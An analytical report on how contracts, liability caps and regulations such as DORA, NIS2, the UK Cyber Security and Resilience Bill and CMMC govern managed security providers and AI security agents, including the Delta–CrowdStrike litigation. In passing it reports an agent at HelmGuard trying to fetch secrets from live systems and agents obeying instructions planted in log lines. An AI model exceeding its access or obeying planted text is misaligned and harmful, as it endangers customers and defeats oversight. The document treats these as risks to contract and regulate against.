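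Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, model a provider that serves several firms. Each firm chooses how much effort to put into its own security, and the provider chooses how much to put into each firm's. Both kinds of effort cost money and make a breach less likely. Neither side can observe the other's effort, so payments depend only on whether a breach happens. In the usual contract, the provider gives the firm a refund after a breach. The main result is that no refund, whatever its size, leads both sides to make the effort that would be best for them jointly.

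As a simplified example, suppose a breach would cost a firm $800,000. The firm and its provider can each do $10,000 of extra work a year that lowers the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. Each piece of work prevents $16,000 of expected loss, so both are worth doing. But each side compares its $10,000 cost only with the part of the loss it would bear itself.

| Refund after a breach | Value of the firm's work to the firm | Value of the provider's work to the provider | Who does the work |
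|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $0 | The firm |
| $200,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | The firm |
| $400,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | Neither |
| $600,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | The provider |
| $800,000 | $0 | $16,000 | The provider |

A refund can only divide the loss between the two sides, but each side would have the full incentive only if it bore the whole loss. An even split gives the worst result in this example.

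Lee and colleagues find that neither penalties paid to an outsider nor costs that are simply lost after a breach solve the problem. If the provider had to refund $200,000 and give another $400,000 to charity after a breach, both sides would do the work. But together they would lose the extra $400,000 in every breach that still happened, and the provider would raise its fee to cover this. (A government fine is different for society as a whole, since the public receives the money.) Lee and colleagues also find that the problem can get worse when one firm's security protects others, as it does when a cleaned-up network stops passing on attacks.

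The proposed solution is a contract between the provider and at least two of its customers. In the example, the provider would pay $600,000 after a breach, with $200,000 going to the victim and $400,000 to the other customers. Both the victim and the provider then have enough at stake, and no money leaves the group. Customers would have to accept that the provider's other clients learn of their breaches and profit from them, which may explain why such contracts are not standard. The scheme also seems unsuited to a mass breach. If an intruder reached 1,000 customers at once, the provider would owe $600 million, and there might be no unharmed customers left to receive a share.

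Contracts that limit refunds to the fee are near the top of the table. If the firm pays $60,000 a year and can recover no more than that, the provider gains at most $1,200 from its extra work. The firm has plenty of reason to be careful because it bears nearly the whole loss. A higher refund would therefore probably do more good than harm at most firms, at least until it covered a large share of the loss.

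A refund is due only if somebody notices the breach. *Outsourcing Information Security* found that a provider handling both prevention and detection has a reason not to look too hard for breaches. An AI agent could reduce this problem by giving the customer a log of every search it made and every case it closed. The customer could then see more of the provider's effort than it could with human analysts, although a long log does not prove good judgment.

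### Clauses for a security agent

Ordinary software contracts were not written for a program that can lock out a company's staff. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that standard indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) typically do not extend to what an AI agent does or fails to do. If a security agent wrongly shut down a firm's ordering system and the firm's customers sued, the firm might have no clear way to recover the cost from the vendor. The table lists terms that would help and the failure each is meant to address.

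| Clause | What to agree | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do alone, with approval, or never | The agent shuts down a vital server, and the provider replies that the customer gave it permission |
| Use of data | No training on the customer's cases without consent, and no names in shared memory | One customer's details appear in another's report |
| Subcontractors and model changes | Advance notice, a right to object, and results on past intrusions | A new model misses attacks that the old one caught |
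| Breach notice | A deadline in hours, counted from first suspicion | An intruder adds credentials before the customer hears anything |
| Logs | A copy of what the agent read and did, with the model version | Only the provider can reconstruct the incident |
| Audit | A right to test the agent with simulated attacks and planted text | A clean report that never covered the agent |
| Liability | A separate, higher cap for breaches and wrongful containment, backed by insurance | The customer recovers a small fraction of its loss |
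| Deletion and exit | Export in open formats, help with the handover, and deletion by subcontractors too | The customer cannot leave, or its telemetry stays behind |

The first clause works best alongside a policy gate. A contract can settle who pays if an agent does something the parties had ruled out, but it cannot stop the agent from isolating the wrong machine. The clause should also cover inaction, because a promise only to avoid unauthorised actions does not apply when the agent closes a real intrusion as harmless.

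A provider's duty to report a breach depends heavily on how the contract defines one. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day* (2026) notes that vendors' standard terms may define their duties after an incident narrowly. Mayer Brown suggests asking whether "cybersecurity incident" includes prompt injection, poisoned memory and an agent that misbehaves without any attacker. If the definition covers only unauthorised access, a provider might not have to report that its agent followed instructions planted in a log line, since the agent was authorised to do everything it did.

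In 2026 tests, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a network's isolation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it in its logs, and checked them only after an unrelated event prompted a review. The firm recommends that agreements require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach the customer's, even if the customer has no contract with the company where the incident began. For a hosted agent, this means that the managed provider has to obtain the same promise from its model company and cloud company. Otherwise, the provider could fail to notify its customers because nobody had informed it.

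A deletion promise does little to protect data that a model has already learned from, so the training clause must be in place before the service starts. Exit terms should also specify who keeps backups. When the software company PocketOS lost data in an incident involving an AI agent, it had to rely on a three-month-old backup and fill the gaps from emails and calendars, according to the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers. The firm recommends agreeing on AI-specific tests that an agent must pass before the customer accepts it.

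A small firm that has to accept a standard contract can still choose between vendors based on their terms. Insurers or trade associations could bargain for many small firms at once.

### One year's fees against a large loss

A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other, often one year's fees. The company with 20,000 employees in the earlier cost comparison pays $2.4 million a year for a hosted service. If a faulty update cost it $100 million, a cap of one year's fees would limit its recovery to 2.4% of the loss. A cap of five years' fees would raise the limit to 12%.

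The company may recover even less. Baker Donelson's *Securing your interests in your cybersecurity architecture* notes that these clauses often exclude indirect or consequential damages, which vendors tend to say include lost sales. If $99 million of the company's loss was lost sales and the contract excluded them, it could claim only the $1 million it spent on repairs.

Low caps also weaken a vendor's incentive to prevent outages. Suppose a vendor could halve the yearly chance of a mass outage, from 2% to 1%, by spending $5 million a year on better testing. If such an outage costs customers $5.4 billion, as Parametrix estimated for large US companies in 2024, the testing prevents $54 million of expected losses a year. But if liability is capped at a year's fees, and the affected customers pay $300 million a year in total, the testing saves the vendor only $3 million a year in expected payments.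 That is less than the testing costs, so a vendor that considered only liability would skip it.

Vendors also have to protect their reputations. According to *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the 2024 outage, which erased $25 billion of market value. The shares later recovered, but even if only a tenth of such a fall lasted, the testing in the example would save shareholders $25 million a year on average, five times its cost. Concern for reputation may therefore do more than any contract to make vendors prevent failures that make headlines. It has much less effect when an agent misses intrusions at a few small firms, because other buyers never find out.

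There are good arguments for capping a provider's liability. A provider that charges a small firm $19,000 a year could not pay for unlimited losses, so a promise to cover them would be worthless. The customer also knows better than the provider which of its own systems are valuable, and can prepare for their loss. In the double moral hazard model, full compensation would leave the customer with little reason to do so. But a cap so low that it barely affects the provider's decisions is hard to defend. A customer could reasonably ask for a higher cap on a short list of failures that only the provider controls, such as releasing an update without testing it.

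### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and puts its loss at about $500 million. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million, less than 2% of Delta's figure.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud as well as breach of contract. It needed the additional claims because the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability, and Georgia courts generally do not let such limits shield a party from liability for gross negligence. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's central allegation, that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike filed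 its own case in federal court, seeking to limit its liability.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims go ahead, along with a narrower version of its fraud claim. Delta had withdrawn two other claims. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* emphasises that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasises the parts she threw out. KSL's reading seems more accurate, because the claims that could let Delta recover more than the cap survived. But Ellerbe did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, since at that stage a judge decides only whether the customer's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

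The trespass claim could matter most for AI agents. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports CrowdStrike's defence that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. Delta replied that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates. If Delta wins on this point, a general permission to update software may not cover every change delivered through another channel, and a vendor that replaces an agent's model without notice might face a similar claim. If CrowdStrike wins, customers who want such limits will have to write them into the contract.

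CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame part of Delta's loss on the airline, saying it had outdated systems and refused offers of help. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. But Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. A jury may have to decide how much each side's preparation contributed to the loss. This preparation is the unobservable effort in Lee and colleagues' contracts.

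The case was still in the courts in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. A federal judge has dismissed two other suits against CrowdStrike. In June 2025 he dismissed the passengers' suit, ruling that federal airline law overrode their claims, and they appealed. In January 2026 he dismissed a suit by shareholders, ruling that they had not plausibly alleged an intent to defraud, but he let them try to amend it. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reports that passengers may pursue some claims against Delta itself.

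Some customers may have been compensated. In another dispute, United Airlines' cyber insurer argues that it owes nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. This is the insurer's claim, not a court's finding. If it is right, customers may be receiving more money through private settlements than the public record suggests.

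### From advice to binding rules

In May 2022, cyber agencies from the same five countries that issued the 2026 guidance on AI agents published a joint advisory on managed service providers. It was an early attempt to divide security duties between providers and customers. Providers were to separate customers' data and avoid using the same administrator credentials for several customers. Customers were to check that the contract covered the security they needed, arrange for anything it left out, and keep provider accounts out of their internal administrator groups. Both were to require multi-factor authentication and keep important logs for at least six months, and contracts were to state how and when the provider would report an incident. The advisory was not binding and predated agents that act by themselves, but its division of duties still fits them reasonably well.

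Since then, governments have made some of this advice compulsory for certain organisations. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Whom they bind | What they leave out about AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Applies since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, plus designated critical providers | Which actions an agent may take alone |
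| EU NIS2 directive | In force, but some countries have not yet put it into national law | Managed security providers of medium size or larger, and many of their customers | Standards for an agent's verdicts or wrongful containment |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Medium-sized and large managed providers, data centres and designated suppliers | Mandatory reports of near misses |
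| US defence cybersecurity certification (CMMC) | Phasing in until 2028 | Defence contractors, and through them their outside providers | Tests of an agent's judgment or resistance to planted text |

### DORA and NIS2

DORA regulates providers mostly through their customers. Under Article 28, a financial firm stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and, for important functions, plan how it would leave the provider. Before signing, Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether it could replace the provider and whether long chains of subcontractors would make supervision difficult.

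Under Article 30, every contract must describe the service, say where the provider will process data, guarantee the return of data when the contract ends, and require the provider to help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the customer rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period on exit. The provider must report developments that could materially affect its service, which a bank could read as covering a change of AI model. But Article 30 does not mention models, and it sets no minimum for what a provider must pay after a failure, so a contract can meet every requirement and still cap liability at one year's fees.

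European supervisors also oversee some providers directly. Their first list of critical providers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist maker of endpoint sensors. The supervisors can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. They can't fine it simply for rejecting a recommendation, but they can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can then make financial firms stop using the service, though this would be difficult if half the banks in a country depended on the provider.

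Much of the pressure therefore still falls on customers. In a letter of July 2026, the European Central Bank gave the largest banks until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks, with faster patching among the priorities (Maples Group, *Ireland Update*, 2026).

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, managed security providers must manage risks in their own systems and supply chains. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Where appropriate, they must tell customers whose service an incident is likely to affect. Under detailed EU rules, a complete outage of a managed security service counts as a significant incident if it lasts more than 30 minutes. The directive also says customers should be especially careful in choosing such providers, because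 attackers target them and they are closely involved in customers' operations.

A managed provider has these duties whether people or AI agents do the work. But an agent's wrong verdict is not necessarily an incident under NIS2. For example, if an agent overlooks a stolen session at one small customer, the provider's own service has run without interruption and no outsider has entered the provider's systems.

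NIS2 also depends on national laws, which were due in October 2024. France still had none in force in late 2026. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed its version on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, and that a joint committee of both chambers must still agree on the text. The law would cover more than 18,000 companies, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important ones. The Assembly's text also treats technological lock-in and the ability to replace critical software as security matters, which partly addresses the problem of dependence. Inspections would build up over two years, so French providers may not face full enforcement until about four years after the EU's deadline.

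### The British bill

Britain's current cybersecurity rules, from 2018, don't cover managed service providers. According to ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs*, the new bill would cover about 1,100 of them, those with at least 50 staff and turnover above €10 million. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that a provider qualifies if it manages customers' IT on an ongoing basis by connecting to their systems. A hosted security agent with access to a customer's accounts would probably meet this definition. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers to these providers, which might let them regulate the company that supplies the agent's AI model.

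The bill would require a first notice to regulators within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says a provider would then have to identify and inform the customers likely to have suffered harm. Mondaq's earlier summary says the UK does not require such notice. Even this notice could come much too late, since the ConnectWise intruder needed only minutes to add credentials in one tenant. A customer that wants a warning within the hour will still have to negotiate for it.

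The bill is one of the few laws of this kind that addresses AI agents. In October, the UK's AI minister promised a specialist team for major incidents involving agents and said the government would consider changes to the bill (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The House of Lords then added a clause on agents. Miller says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her with an answer.

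Miller objects that companies cannot lose oversight they never had, and that reporting near misses remains voluntary. At his own company, HelmGuard, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. No incident followed, so the clause would not apply. The clause also leaves a gap for security agents, because it is unclear whether anyone has lost control of an agent that misreads an alert and disables 200 innocent accounts while staying within its permissions.

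The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

Financial firms face separate expectations. In November, British regulators began a consultation on cyber resilience that would clarify existing requirements without adding new rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes that containment can itself push an important service past the disruption limits a bank must respect. An agent that takes a payment system offline may therefore stop an intruder but create a regulatory problem. The bank needs to decide in advance which risk it prefers, because the agent cannot make that decision.

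The Treasury can also place critical suppliers to the financial sector under direct supervision, and it recently designated five more. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* notes that the supervision covers only specific services to the sector, not a supplier's whole business.

### US defence contractors and their providers

The United States has no general law on managed security providers, but the Defense Department's certification programme, CMMC, applies to some of them. It treats an outside firm as an "external service provider" if the firm handles either controlled government information or "security protection data", which includes logs and configuration details. A provider that handles only a contractor's telemetry is therefore still included in the contractor's assessment.

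The requirements depend on what data the provider holds and whether it is a cloud company. A cloud company must meet the government's FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent if it handles controlled information, but not if it handles only security data. A managed provider that is not a cloud company needs no certificate of its own, because the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's system. The provider and the contractor must document which of them performs each security requirement. The data a provider holds can change during an investigation. If an agent opens a suspicious email and the attachment contains controlled drawings, a service that was supposed to hold only logs now holds controlled information.

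Under the department's schedule, many contracts will require certification by outside assessors from 10 November 2026. The main requirements cover areas such as access control, logging and incident response, so an assessor can ask which account an agent uses and what that account may do. They include no test of whether the agent judges alerts well. New York's financial regulator has addressed AI more directly. According to Mayer Brown, the regulator's October 2025 guidance requires firms to cover AI use and audit rights in their vendor contracts.

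### Who has paid so far

Some regulators have fined suppliers for security failures. In March 2025, the UK's data-protection regulator fined Advanced, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack that began through an account without multi-factor authentication. It was the regulator's first fine on a company that processes data for others. In October 2025, it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million. Capita's monitoring had raised an alert within ten minutes of the intrusion, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the machine. The Capita fine is relevant to security agents because it punished slow containment as well as weak prevention. Both fines relied on the theft of personal data, so a provider whose mistake only stopped customers from working might have escaped them.

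US enforcement has sometimes targeted the customer rather than the provider. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations, including that it used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the required security standard. The host was not part of the settlement. This gives contractors a strong reason to check their providers but puts no direct pressure on the providers.

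Evidence that such rules improve security is limited but mildly encouraging. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* reports that a 2020 review found the existing British regulations were raising security standards, though sectors applied them inconsistently. But the government was reviewing its own rules, and higher standards do not necessarily reduce losses.

Incident counts are even harder to interpret. In October 2026, financial firms reported the second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in five years, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That could mean rules are failing, attackers have better AI, or firms have become more willing to report. A law that requires more reporting will usually make the situation look worse at first.

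### Measuring whether the rules reduce harm

The British threshold would allow a fairly good test of whether regulation reduces breaches and customers' losses. Managed providers with 45 employees are probably much like those with 55, but only the larger ones would come under the new rules. Researchers could compare providers just above and below the threshold, before and after the law takes effect. If regulation cut the share of providers suffering a serious breach each year from 5% to 3%, detecting the difference would usually take about 1,500 provider-years of data in each group, or five years of data on 300 providers. Researchers would also have to check whether firms stay small to avoid the law. Europe offers another comparison, since some countries put NIS2 into national law years before others.

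Regulators could use unannounced drills to test breach notices before anyone can measure losses. They would tell a provider to assume that an intruder had stolen one of its application credentials, then time how long each customer waited for a message that named the affected permissions and explained how to withdraw them. If regulated providers took six hours and unregulated ones took three days, the rules would be having a useful effect. If both took three days but the regulated ones had better paperwork, Miller's complaint would look justified.

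The effect of liability is harder to isolate because confident providers may accept higher caps than careless ones. An insurer could offer a random half of its managed providers cheaper cover in return for raising their liability caps from one year's fees to five years' fees. It would then track how often each group tested updates, re-examined cases its agents had closed and caused losses to customers. It should also record customers' precautions, because Lee and colleagues' model predicts that better compensation could make customers less careful.
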